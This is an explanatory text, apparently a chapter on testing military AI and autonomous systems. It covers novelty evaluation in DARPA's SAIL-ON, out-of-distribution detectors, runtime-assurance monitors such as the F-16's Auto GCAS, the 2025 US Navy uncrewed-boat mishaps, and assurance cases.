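Engineers can test a system on an unfamiliar situation by leaving that situation out of its training. For example, they train one recogniser on pictures of all four kinds of ground in the aircraft's envelope, and a second on the same number of pictures but none of woodland. They test both on woodland, then repeat the exercise for each of the other three kinds of ground. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of vehicles each recogniser found.

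| Ground withheld | Recogniser trained on all four | Recogniser trained without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare earth | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| Grass or crops | 94 | 88 | 6 |
| Woodland | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| Town | 88 | 53 | 35 |

The table is more informative than a single test on snow would be, because it shows how much the loss varies between environments. Training on one kind of open ground seems to prepare the recogniser for another, but nothing else in the training set prepares it for towns. Cody and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits was in effect a withheld-factor test too, because the network had trained only on upright digits.

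Because training involves chance, engineers should train several recognisers for each row and compare the averages. They should also check for leaks, where a recogniser has already learned from the kind of terrain it is meant not to have seen. A picture filed under "crops" may have a wood along its edge, and a recogniser that started from a general-purpose network may have learned about forests from holiday photographs before the military training began. Either kind of leak will make the measured loss of performance too small.

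The test also evaluates substitutes for the recogniser that units will receive. The one that scored 62 per cent was trained without woodland data, which the fielded recogniser's training will include. The score therefore reflects the training method, and engineers have to assume that the fielded recogniser, trained by the same method, would do similarly badly in conditions missing from its own training data.

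How far can they carry that assumption? Suppose the next unfamiliar kind of ground were a random draw from the same pool as the *n* kinds they withheld. Each of the *n* + 1 kinds would then be equally likely to cause the largest loss, so the chance that the new one is worse than all the others is

1 / (n + 1)

With four kinds of ground, the chance is one in five. Reducing it to one in twenty would require engineers to withhold 19 kinds in turn. The calculation also assumes that conditions are drawn at random, but engineers can withhold only those they have pictures of, which are likely to be more ordinary than the conditions nobody expects.

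### Novelties invented by a separate team

Another method has people outside the development team invent novelties and keep them secret from the developers. The largest public trial of this idea was DARPA's Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), which ran from 2019 to 2023. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), ten teams designed agents, which are programs that perceive a situation and act in it, and six teams evaluated them. A firewall separated the two groups because researchers are not really surprised by novelties they invent themselves. DARPA also tested each agent in several settings, including Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, which made it harder to win with a trick that suited one game.

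DARPA's call for proposals *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defined a novel situation as one that violates an implicit or explicit assumption about the agents, the environment or their interactions. Military testers can apply this definition by taking the assumptions in an envelope document, such as "the enemy uses only the twelve vehicle types in the library" or "the maps are less than a year old", and breaking them one at a time. Implicit assumptions are harder to break because nobody has written them down, and an outsider may notice them sooner than the designers do.

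SAIL-ON's researchers sorted novelties into eight classes by which part of the world changes. The chess examples here come from Holder and colleagues, and the military ones from Chadwick and colleagues, who simulated an AI-controlled fighter attacking an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers.

| Class | Change in chess | Change in the air attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board gains extra columns | A civilian town lies near the target |
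| Agents | The opponent has a new opening | The missiles have a longer range |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | A launcher becomes mobile, or turns out to be a decoy |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops start in each other's places | A sensor breaks and sends nothing |
| Interactions | Taking a piece costs the player a piece | A compromised sensor sends false data |
| Environment or rules | Every third turn, all pieces move forward a square | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
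| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | The launchers hunt the fighter instead of guarding the store |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a while | An enemy fighter appears halfway through |

The eight classes group novelty differently from the four kinds above. For example, a longer missile range is an extreme value of a familiar factor, a delay in firing may be a factor nobody listed, and a decoy is an enemy's deliberate trick. Testers can best use the classes as a checklist, because a team of radar specialists might easily fill the first three rows and never consider that the launchers' orders could change.

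The firewall hid particular novelties from the agents' developers, but not the classes of novelty. Under DARPA's call, all the teams were to revise the list of classes together. Developers therefore knew that an opponent's goals might change and could prepare for that general kind of change, which is more notice than a real enemy gives.

### The SAIL-ON protocol and its measures

An evaluation consisted of many trials, each beginning with a run of ordinary tasks. The evaluators then introduced a novelty at a point the agent could not predict and kept it in place until the trial ended. The agent had to notice the change and then recover its performance. *NovPhy* (2023), a test bed based on Angry Birds, uses the same protocol and resets the agent after every trial so that it can't carry over what it has learned.

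*NovPhy* applies one novelty from each of the eight classes to five physical tasks, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target, which gives 40 cases. In one case gravity is reversed, and in another a fan blows objects sideways. Each case is designed so that an agent must deal with the novelty to complete the task. Otherwise, an agent might pass because the change did not matter.

A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. The detection score is the share of such trials:

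CDT = correctly detected trials / all trials

An agent that raises a false alarm in one trial of ten, misses the change in two, and detects it correctly in seven gets a detection score of 0.7. Evaluators also record how many novel tasks passed before the agent detected the change, but they average this delay only over the trials with correct detections. Readers need both the detection score and the delay, because an agent that detects only one change in ten, but does so immediately, gets a perfect score for speed.

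To measure recovery, Holder and colleagues compare the agent with a baseline, a good program that has no means of handling novelty. They use two ratios:

NRP = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

PTI = agent's performance after the change / (agent's + baseline's performance after it)

If the baseline won 60 per cent of games before the change and 15 per cent after it, and the agent wins 45 per cent after it, both ratios are 0.75. If the agent instead wins only 3 per cent and the baseline 1 per cent, the second ratio is still 0.75, but the first drops to 0.05. A researcher looking for progress may prefer the second ratio, but a commander would want the first, because an agent can do better than a failing baseline and still win very few games.

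### What the trials found

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results for one team's Monopoly agent, which an independent evaluator tested alongside other teams' agents. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, with a novelty introduced in one game and kept for the rest. The novelties were new classes, attributes or representations, each with three levels of difficulty. The figures are rounded percentages.

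| Novelty | Changes detected | Games won | Best rival's detection | Best rival's games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76 | – | 64 |
| Class, easy | 40 | 71 | 20 | 58 |
| Class, medium | 47 | 65 | 20 | 62 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 29 | 24 | 43 |
| Attribute, easy | 90 | 70 | 80 | 62 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 94 | 90 | 69 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 62 | 20 | 46 |
| Representation, easy | 52 | 75 | 3 | 58 |
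| Representation, medium | 32 | 78 | 13 | 51 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 82 | 20 | 68 |

How often the agent detected a change had little to do with how often it won. It noticed a hard new class twice as often as its best rival did but won only 29 per cent of those games, not much more than the 25 per cent expected of each of four equal players. It usually missed the change when given a hard new representation, yet won 82 per cent of the time, more than in the ordinary game. Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the programme as a whole. Some agents coped because their approach never depended on the detail that changed.

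The difficulty grades were also unreliable. The agent won more games under the "hard" change of representation than under the "easy" one. After three major evaluations, Holder and colleagues concluded that nobody has a clear way to measure in advance how difficult a novelty will be, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. Testers who plan to move from easy surprises to hard ones may therefore get the order wrong.

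Holder and colleagues report in their 2025 review that agents improved at detecting and adapting to changes in the physical tasks of *NovPhy*, but that people still did better. They also acknowledge that the firewall makes the results difficult for reviewers to check, because the novelties are hidden.

The programme included a military simulation because board games and video games differ from a battlefield. In Chadwick and colleagues' scenario, the fighter succeeds as long as the enemy missiles keep their usual range. When the range increases, the agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft to be shot down. It scores 1 point for destroying the target without losses, half a point for failing to destroy the target but losing nothing, and 0 for losing aircraft or running out of time.

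The score alone cannot show whether an agent detected the novelty. Chadwick and colleagues treat the half point for aborting a mission as a sign that the agent did so and sensibly gave up, but an agent that aborted every mission would also get half a point each time. An agent that destroyed the target by luck would get credit for understanding a change it never noticed. Testers should record separately whether the agent raised an alarm, what it did next and how the mission ended.

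Testers should also vary the size of each novelty. Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing the missile range from a bell curve centred on 50 kilometres for an easy novelty, 55 for a medium one and 60 for a hard one. With the spreads they suggest, a randomly drawn "easy" missile would outrange a randomly drawn "medium" one about 6 per cent of the time. This overlap does little harm if testers record each missile's actual range and plot performance against it.

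SAIL-ON's agents were supposed to adapt while they worked, without help from their developers. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues go further and argue that a fully developed system should get better at handling adverse events after experiencing them, as an immune system does. That would be valuable in a long war, but it would be a problem for testers, because once an aircraft has revised its own model during a mission, the test results describe an earlier version of it.

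### Detecting that something is unfamiliar

A system that can't be relied on to handle unfamiliar situations might still be able to detect them. An out-of-distribution detector is a program that tries to detect when an input differs from the training distribution. A simple one checks the recogniser's confidence score. If the recogniser labels a shape "tank" with a score of 0.97, the detector lets the report through, but if the score is 0.55, it raises an alarm. Another type compares the recogniser's internal description of a picture with those of the training pictures, and raises an alarm if none of them is close. Engineers use familiar pictures to set the alarm threshold, for example so that 5 per cent of them cause a false alarm. They must decide separately what the aircraft should do after an alarm.

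An ordinary classifier's confidence can be misleading because the classifier has to choose among the classes it was trained on. Given a new type of vehicle, it will assign the vehicle to one of those classes, possibly with a high confidence score.

Some novelties are impossible to detect from the picture, however good the program. Let *a* be the share of familiar pictures that cause a false alarm and *m* the share of novel pictures that the detector misses. The detector then raises an alarm on a share 1 − *m* of the novel pictures and a share *a* of the familiar ones. Those two shares cannot differ by more than *d*, the total variation distance between the two groups of pictures, so

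a + m ≥ 1 − d

If *d* is 0.3 and engineers allow 5 per cent false alarms, the detector must miss at least 65 per cent of the novel pictures. A tank disguised to look exactly like a farm trailer gives a *d* of zero, so no detector working from that picture can do better than chance, even though the situation is new and dangerous. A different sensor might help, since a trailer with a warm engine deck would look unusual on a thermal camera.

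A system may also raise an alarm over a change that makes no practical difference. Chadwick and colleagues call such a change a nuisance novelty, and give the example of a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent's model allows 50. Similarly, an aircraft flying over a field of solar panels for the first time may raise an alarm although it can find tanks there perfectly well. A crew that gets several such alarms an hour will probably stop reading them.

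A further limit applies even when novel pictures look nothing like familiar ones. A perfect detector then exists, but the developers have to find it without seeing the novel pictures. It must accept the familiar pictures and others like them, but the training data do not show how similar those others must be. Any detector that accepts more than the exact training pictures will miss some conceivable kind of novelty entirely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in several settings no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal detector. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, but a developer who promises to detect every kind of novelty is promising too much.

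Developers often train a novelty detector on sample novelties. This may make it much better at catching those samples, but testers then need novelties from another source to find out whether it has learned anything more general.

Engineers can use the withheld-factor test to measure how often a detector for unfamiliar pictures warns of the recogniser's misses. They fit the detector to the recogniser trained without woodland pictures and fly both over woodland. The recogniser misses 38 per cent of the vehicles there. If the detector raises an alarm for 60 per cent of those misses, the aircraft misses 0.38 × 0.40, or about 15 per cent, of the vehicles without warning. That figure is more useful to a crew than the detector's score alone, because it leaves out unfamiliar pictures that the recogniser handled correctly.

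A shared benchmark would make it easier to compare detectors from different companies. Sofia and colleagues want Europe's defence sector to have an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029. Developers will study the novelties in an open benchmark and prepare for them, so testers would still need a private set of novelties.

### From invented novelties to real ones

Suppose that a separate team invents 20 novelties and the aircraft copes with all of them. The programme office would like to conclude that it will cope with the surprises of a real war. Its argument would run like this:

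1. The aircraft coped with the 20 novelties that the team invented.
2. The aircraft and crew in the war will be the same as in the test.
3. The novelties of the war will be no harder for them than the invented ones.
4. The aircraft will therefore probably cope with most novelties in the war.

Testers can check the first premise if they decided beforehand what "cope" means and whether an aborted mission counts. The programme office can do much to make the second true by freezing the software and training crews to the same standard. The claim that real novelties will be no harder than the ones in the tests is by far the weakest part of the argument.

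Even if the real novelties came from the same pool as the invented ones, 20 successes would let the testers claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the aircraft would fail on fewer than about 14 per cent of them. There are good reasons to doubt that they do. Sparrow and colleagues point out that testers of autonomous systems are unlikely to know how often different situations will occur, even without an adversary. When there is an adversary, the novelties that matter most are those the adversary chose because the aircraft fails on them.

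Novelties invented for tests also tend to leave the task possible. *NovPhy* includes only altered tasks that an agent can still complete, which is sensible for comparing agents. But in a war, some enemy tricks may leave the aircraft with no way of finding the tanks.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *s* be the share of real novelties that belong to the pool the inventors drew from. If the aircraft fails on up to 14 per cent of those and, at worst, on all the others, its failure rate on novelties could be as high as

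0.14s + (1 − s)

If *s* is 0.7, that is about 40 per cent. Nobody knows the value of *s*, and an enemy who learns what the testers tried will work to reduce it.

Testers can roughly estimate how many novelties the inventors missed by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team thinks of 30 novelties, the other thinks of 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found half of the second team's novelties. If it has also found half of all the novelties that people like them could invent, there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 42 different novelties, which leaves about 18 that neither team thought of. This is probably an underestimate, because two teams of officers from the same staff college will tend to think of the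 same novelties and miss the same ones. Adding a team of farmers, smugglers or teenage gamers might improve the estimate more than adding a third team of officers.

Testers could also use past wars as a check. They could give a team the intelligence that NATO had in early 1999, ask it to invent novelties for an air campaign over Kosovo, and see whether its list includes missile crews who control their radar emissions. The team would have to exclude people who know how the war went. If teams regularly miss most of the surprises of past wars, the results will give commanders reason to distrust the claim that real novelties will be no harder than invented ones. The claim becomes more believable if teams find most of them, at least for enemies who think like those of the past.

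Failures on invented situations are much stronger evidence than passes. If the aircraft fails in 12 of the 20 invented situations, those weaknesses are real whether or not the 20 resemble the next war, and an enemy may find others like them. If a new version of the software then handles 17 of the 20, it is probably the better choice for an unfamiliar valley.

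## What the system does when it leaves its envelope

Even a well-tested aircraft will sometimes leave its operational envelope because fog thickens, an enemy jams for longer than expected, or a commander sends it somewhere new. Its designers have to decide beforehand how it will detect this and what it will do next.

One approach is runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor watches the system in operation and can hand control to a fallback behaviour when the system should not continue. Engineers then have to show that the monitor acts in time and that the fallback works, which is usually much easier than proving that a learned component always behaves well. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists runtime assurance among methods for planning and running tests, which makes sense because a monitor that protects an aircraft in service can also protect it during tests.

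### How runtime assurance works

Suppose the notional reconnaissance aircraft gets a second learned component, which chooses its route. One danger is that it will fly too far and run out of power on the way home. With invented figures, runtime assurance against this would work as follows:

1. The monitor measures the battery's charge, the distance to the launch point and the wind. It takes these directly from instruments and doesn't use the learned component's own estimates.
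2. A switching rule determines when the monitor takes over. At 20 metres a second, the flight home from 12 kilometres takes 10 minutes in still air, but nearly 17 against a headwind of 8 metres a second. The monitor takes over when the battery has just enough charge for the flight home in the current wind plus five minutes.
3. A short hand-written program flies the aircraft home in a straight line, high enough to clear every hill on the map. Because the program does so little, engineers can check nearly everything it does.
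4. The learned component gets control back only after the spare charge has stayed above ten minutes' worth for a full minute, perhaps because the wind has dropped. If control changed hands at five minutes in both directions, a gusty wind could switch it back and forth every few seconds.

The rule has to act early enough for the fallback to finish before the aircraft reaches the limit. It also covers only the danger it was written for. This monitor would get the aircraft home, but it would not help a battalion whose aircraft flew over a tank and failed to recognise it.

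American operational testers have to support such arrangements. According to the manual on AI-enabled systems, fielded systems may need, for example, automated alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to earlier versions or "safer modes". The Department of Defense also wants AI to be "governable", which includes the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

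### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to a human pilot, who may black out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. It uses a terrain map and the aircraft's speed and heading to assess the risk of a collision, and warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it pulls the aircraft up (Taipei Times, *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July*, 2026). The pilot can take back control once the aircraft is safe (FliegerWeb, *Auto-GCAS für F-35*).

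The system waits until the last instant, which simple geometry can approximate. Suppose an aircraft diving at an angle γ and a speed v pulls out along a circle of radius r, after a delay of t seconds. It has to start when its height above the ground is

h = r(1 − cos γ) + v × t × sin γ

plus a safety margin. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, gives a second-by-second account of one dive by a student pilot. The instructor called on the student to recover at 12,320 feet, and again two seconds later at 10,800 feet, with the aircraft in a 55-degree dive. Less than two seconds after that, during the third call, Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, or about 335 metres a second. With an assumed radius of 2,900 metres and a delay of one second, an aircraft in that dive would lose about 1,240 metres in the pull-up and 270 during the delay. The real algorithms are more complex,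 but the calculation needs only quantities that engineers can measure, look up or work out from the aircraft's design.

Between 1992 and 2004 the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which a pilot flew a working F-16 into the ground, with 24 deaths, according to an engineer quoted by DefenceTalk. Such accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98 per cent of them. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't confirm the 98 per cent figure. The saves are still good evidence that the monitor and the fallback work together in real emergencies. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according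 to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

According to Air Combat Command, one design requirement is that the system should activate only when it has to. A pilot flying low on purpose would soon hate a system that kept pulling the aircraft up. Fighter Sweep interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system.

The system also depends on its inputs. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V that had not yet received Auto GCAS disappeared at sea, and the air force said a computer failure might have been the cause. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. Designers should therefore check which single faults would disable both the system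 and its monitor.

### Why the ground is easier to monitor than the unfamiliar

An F-16's instruments can measure how fast it is approaching the ground, so the time left before impact can be predicted from its height. Engineers also know that they are trying to prevent a crash into the ground, and pulling up prevents one over almost any terrain.

A limit defined as "unlike the training data" has none of these advantages. No law relates an out-of-distribution detector's score to the chance that the recogniser will miss a tank. The score may also jump from one picture to the next, so the monitor gets no warning that a limit is approaching. If the detector raises an alarm, nobody can calculate which action will remove the danger, because the alarm does not identify what is wrong.

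Designers can simplify monitoring by expressing as many limits as possible in physical terms. A simple monitor can check limits such as ten minutes without satellite navigation, a wind speed of 12 metres a second or a distance of 3 kilometres from the border. Conditions that cannot be expressed this way, such as a new kind of camouflage net, must be left to the detector, whose alarms are less trustworthy.

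An enemy can interfere with physical measurements too. Auto GCAS on the F-35 relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. False GPS signals could in principle make such a system use the wrong part of its map, so tests of the monitor should include them.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose 1 mission in 100 leaves the envelope. The monitor catches 90 per cent of these exits and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other missions. Out of 10,000 missions, 100 leave the envelope and the monitor catches 90. It also raises 5 per cent of 9,900, or 495, false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are real, or about 15 per cent. In general, if q is the share of missions that leave the envelope, c the share of exits caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

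qc / (qc + (1 − q)f)

The result depends heavily on q, which is a property of the war rather than the monitor. It also depends on f, which engineers can reduce by using two monitors and acting only when both raise an alarm.

| Per 10,000 missions | Exits | Exits caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two monitors that must agree | 100 | 81 | 25 | 77% |
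| One monitor, enemy forces frequent exits | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

The second row assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently, which is probably untrue of two programs that examine the same picture. Even if their mistakes are independent, requiring the monitors to agree nearly doubles the number of missed exits, from 10 to 19.

An operator who flies four missions a day with the single monitor would get an alarm about every four days, but a real one only about once a month. After two months, most people would reasonably assume that the next alarm was false. If a war then starts and the enemy begins to jam and light fires, four in five alarms from the same monitor would be real, but the operator would have learned to ignore them. Training with a realistic number of forced exits would help, as would alarms that show what triggered them, because "no satellite signal for ten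 minutes" is easier to check than "unfamiliar scene".

False alarms also end missions unnecessarily. If the aircraft goes home after every alarm, it abandons 495 sound missions to stop 90 that have left the envelope, or 5.5 for each. This is worthwhile only if continuing outside the envelope does more than 5.5 times as much harm as abandoning a sound mission. For the F-16, an unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and a missed one can be fatal, so its designers could have accepted a worse ratio if the pilots had tolerated it. For the reconnaissance aircraft, going home gives up the whole search. To lose less to doubtful alarms, it could take a second look or mark the report as uncertain, and go home only for limits that the monitor can measure well.

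The 5 per cent target is also demanding because it applies to a whole mission. A monitor that checks once a second makes 5,400 checks in 90 minutes. If those checks were independent, each could have a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 in 105,000. In practice, consecutive checks are correlated, which makes the target easier to meet. Engineers can also require an alarm to persist for several seconds, though this delays the response to a real exit by the same amount.

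### Four kinds of fallback

Designers can choose among four broad kinds of fallback, or use several in turn.

| Fallback | What the notional aircraft would do | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Circle where it is, or land | Power to circle, or somewhere to land | It is an easy target, or the enemy picks it up |
| Return | Fly back to the launch point | A usable position and enough power | An observer follows it to the soldier who launched it |
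| Continue with fewer functions | Send pictures without labelling vehicles | A radio link and somebody free to look | The crew takes an unlabelled picture to mean there are no tanks |
| Ask a person | Describe the problem and wait for an order | A radio link, an alert operator and enough time | Nobody answers before the danger arrives |

Whatever pushes a system out of its envelope may also disable its fallback. An enemy who jams satellite navigation may well jam the radio too, leaving the aircraft without the position it needs to return accurately or a link to ask for help. Designers should therefore check, for each way of leaving the envelope, that the fallback does not depend on what has just failed. If it does, they need a second fallback, which for this aircraft might be to fly away from the front on a compass heading and land.

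Asking a person can be the least reliable choice when time is short, even though it looks like the most cautious. The student pilot's instructor was watching, understood the danger and called three times in about four seconds, but none of the calls had worked by the time the system took over. An operator watching three other aircraft would do no better. An aircraft that asks for help needs a safe action to take while it waits and a time limit after which it acts by itself.

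### The uncrewed boats of 2025

Three mishaps in US Navy tests in 2025 show how such behaviour can go wrong. In one, in May, boats running Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, rejected their inputs and automatically idled during an attempt to launch 30. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them in at nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force" and possible deaths if nobody corrected and checked the configuration at once. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Wall Street Journal article that reported this in November 2025.

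In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Martin Chomsky reports that Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault, which it said was fixed before testing resumed. The company argued that large events where systems built on different assumptions come together are the right place to find such faults. That is reasonable, since testers learn little when nothing fails. But the sailors were complaining about how the risks were managed during the test, and fixing the software later doesn't address that complaint.

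On 23 June, at Channel Islands Harbor in California, an uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat towing it and capsized that boat, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident, which the Navy blamed on an "inadvertent command" in a statement. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), adds that an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the uncrewed boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to keep 80 metres from all other objects.

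In open water this is a sensible safety rule. A boat on a shorter towline cannot follow it, however hard it pulls, so the rule became a hazard when the software ran in a situation it was not meant for. The captain could not take control. L3Harris, which made the software, said that the operator was not its employee and that the software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed craft. Afterwards the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

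In July, again off California, a boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix the software, another uncrewed boat struck the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported the two boats came from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Both companies and the Navy declined to comment. A person with direct knowledge blamed the June and July incidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. Two others said the Pentagon had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris told Reuters it stood behind the safety of its product.

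Published accounts do not make clear whether the boats idled in May as a deliberate fallback or as part of the fault, and Reuters describes the July stall as unexpected. Either way, the boats did what a "stop" fallback would have done, and a motionless boat was a danger to nearby boats. A designer who tests one boat at a time could easily miss this and conclude that stopping is safe.

### Whether a safe fallback always exists

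A military system that leaves its envelope may have no safe fallback equivalent to an automated car's stop at the roadside.

Suppose a company crosses a valley at night because a reconnaissance aircraft is watching the far slope. Smoke drifts in and takes the aircraft outside its envelope. If it goes home, the company is exposed halfway across. If it keeps reporting, the company may trust a false report that the slope is clear. Sending unlabelled pictures is probably better than either, but only if somebody has time to work out what they show through the smoke. None of these options is safe for the company, although all may be safe for the aircraft. An uncrewed lorry that stops on a narrow bridge under artillery fire similarly endangers every vehicle behind it.

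Someone could defend the claim that a safe fallback always exists by defining "safe" as the least harmful option available. The claim is then true, because at least one option must be no more harmful than the others. But the word "safe" no longer offers any reassurance, because people may still die when the system takes that option.

An enemy who can force a system out of its envelope, for example by lighting fires, also triggers its fallback, and a system that stops may be captured. In September 2026 Iran captured a Dive-LD, an uncrewed American submarine made by Anduril, in the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command said that it had malfunctioned more than a day earlier and was effectively "dead in the water", according to Outlook India's *Iran Says It Captured US Submarine Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*. The American account describes a breakdown rather than a deliberate fallback, but a submarine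 that stopped on purpose would have been just as easy to collect. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iranian media published close-up footage of the submarine's sensors and fittings.

The loss may have mattered little. Central Command said that the submarine carried no sensitive data, and Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* quotes Anduril's founder as saying that it was designed for places where capture was "an expected possibility". Designers who expect the enemy to capture some systems can leave secrets out of them, but they have no similar way to protect the soldiers in the valley. The commander there has to choose the fallback before the mission and arrange for something else, such as a second aircraft or a few scouts, to cover the slope if the first aircraft leaves.

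### Testing an exit

To test an exit, testers deliberately push the system across a boundary of its envelope and record when it crossed, when the monitor detected the crossing, when the fallback took control and when the danger ended. The system passes if the whole sequence takes less time than the harm would take to occur. With satellite navigation jammed, the notional aircraft reaches its 100-metre position error limit after ten minutes. If the monitor raises its alarm 30 seconds late, any positions the aircraft reports during the delay may be wrong by up to 105 metres.

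Testers should also vary how the system crosses each boundary, because a monitor that catches a sudden loss of signal may miss false signals that shift the system's estimated position by a metre a second. They should cross each boundary quickly and slowly, cross two at once, and hold the system at the limit to see whether control keeps switching. They should then restore normal conditions and check that the learned component regains control only when the rule allows. The manual on AI-enabled systems defines negative testing as deliberately feeding software invalid or unexpected inputs, and its examples include tests of fault tolerance.

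Some boundaries are too dangerous to cross for real. American testers must combine live systems with simulation partly to explore failures and degraded states safely. To test ground collision avoidance, they could add 1,000 metres to every height in the terrain database and let the pilot dive towards a hill that exists only in the data. To test the boats, they could stall one real boat and steer another towards a simulated copy of it some distance away.

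Testers need repeated runs to support claims about the monitor's reliability. At 95 per cent confidence, 29 exits, all detected, show that it misses fewer than 10 per cent of exits, and 59 ordinary missions without a false alarm show that its false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. But if 1 mission in 100 leaves the envelope, a 5 per cent rate makes most alarms false. For at least half to be real, the rate has to be about 0.9 per cent or lower, and showing that takes about 330 ordinary missions without a false alarm. Testers can collect these by running the monitor, disconnected from the controls, on every flight made for other purposes.

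The Department of Defense also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do outside its envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Its manual does not prescribe a method. One option is to pause a simulated mission just after the aircraft leaves its envelope, ask the operator what it will do in the next minute, and then resume the mission to check the answer. Suppose operators predict correctly in 18 of 20 pauses inside the envelope but in only 7 of 20 outside it. If the aircraft has four possible fallbacks, guessing would give about 5 correct answers in 20, so the operators' predictions outside the envelope are little better than guesses.

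When the system hands control to a person, testers should measure how long the operator takes to give a correct order, because somebody can acknowledge an alarm in two seconds without understanding it. In the test, the system should leave its envelope without notice, late in a shift, while the operator is busy with something else. If most operators of an aircraft need 40 seconds but have only 20, the designers must either give an earlier warning or stop relying on the operator.

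The captain in the June accident was not operating the uncrewed boat, so a test limited to its operators would have left him out. Testers should also ask towboat crews, mechanics and nearby infantry what they expect the system to do when something goes wrong, and whether they know how to stop it.

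## What test results justify about use in the field

Suppose the notional reconnaissance aircraft has finished its tests, and a battalion commander wants to fly it over a particular valley next month. The test results describe how one version of the aircraft performed on certain nights over certain fields, so someone still has to argue that they apply to flights over the valley.

### The argument from test to use

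The argument needs six premises:

1. The aircraft met its criteria in the tests.
2. The scenarios resembled the planned use in the ways that affect performance.
3. The tests covered enough of the operational envelope, including the conditions expected in the valley.
4. Neither the aircraft nor the enemy has changed since then in a way that matters.
5. The crew will obey the employment limits.
6. Performance at the tested level is good enough for this use.

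If all six hold, the commander may use the aircraft there. Testers can do a lot to establish that the scenarios were representative and the coverage sufficient, but they can't control the enemy, the next software update or a crew that ignores the aircraft's limits. They also can't decide alone what is good enough, because that depends on what happens when the aircraft is wrong. Missing one tank in ten may be acceptable if the reports only tell scouts where to look first, but not if a company will cross open ground because the aircraft detected none.

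Meeting the criteria can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. It recommends that programme offices keep revising the measures with testers and operators.

Doubts about the premises add up. Suppose an officer is 90 per cent sure of each of four premises: the scenarios were representative, the coverage was sufficient, nothing relevant has changed and the limits will be obeyed. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If they are not, it is between 60 and 90 per cent. If any premise is false, the commander can no longer rely on the tests to predict how well the aircraft will do in the valley, though it may still do well.

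Permitting a narrower use requires weaker assumptions. The same 40 flights may be enough to justify use over farmland by day, with a second source confirming each report, but far from enough to justify use anywhere in the theatre.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Its use here is to put the premises on paper, where a reviewer can attack them one at a time. For the aircraft, part of it might look like this:

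| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios resemble the valley | Comparison of the range with the valley's terrain and weather records, and of the jammers with the threat report | The enemy starts hiding tanks in barns |
| The tests covered the expected conditions | 30 night runs over farmland, with every factor recorded | No run had wet nets, and the forecast is for rain |
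| Units have the version that passed | Records of software and cameras | An update after the last run |
| Crews obey the limits | Flight logs from exercises | Logs that show flights over the town |

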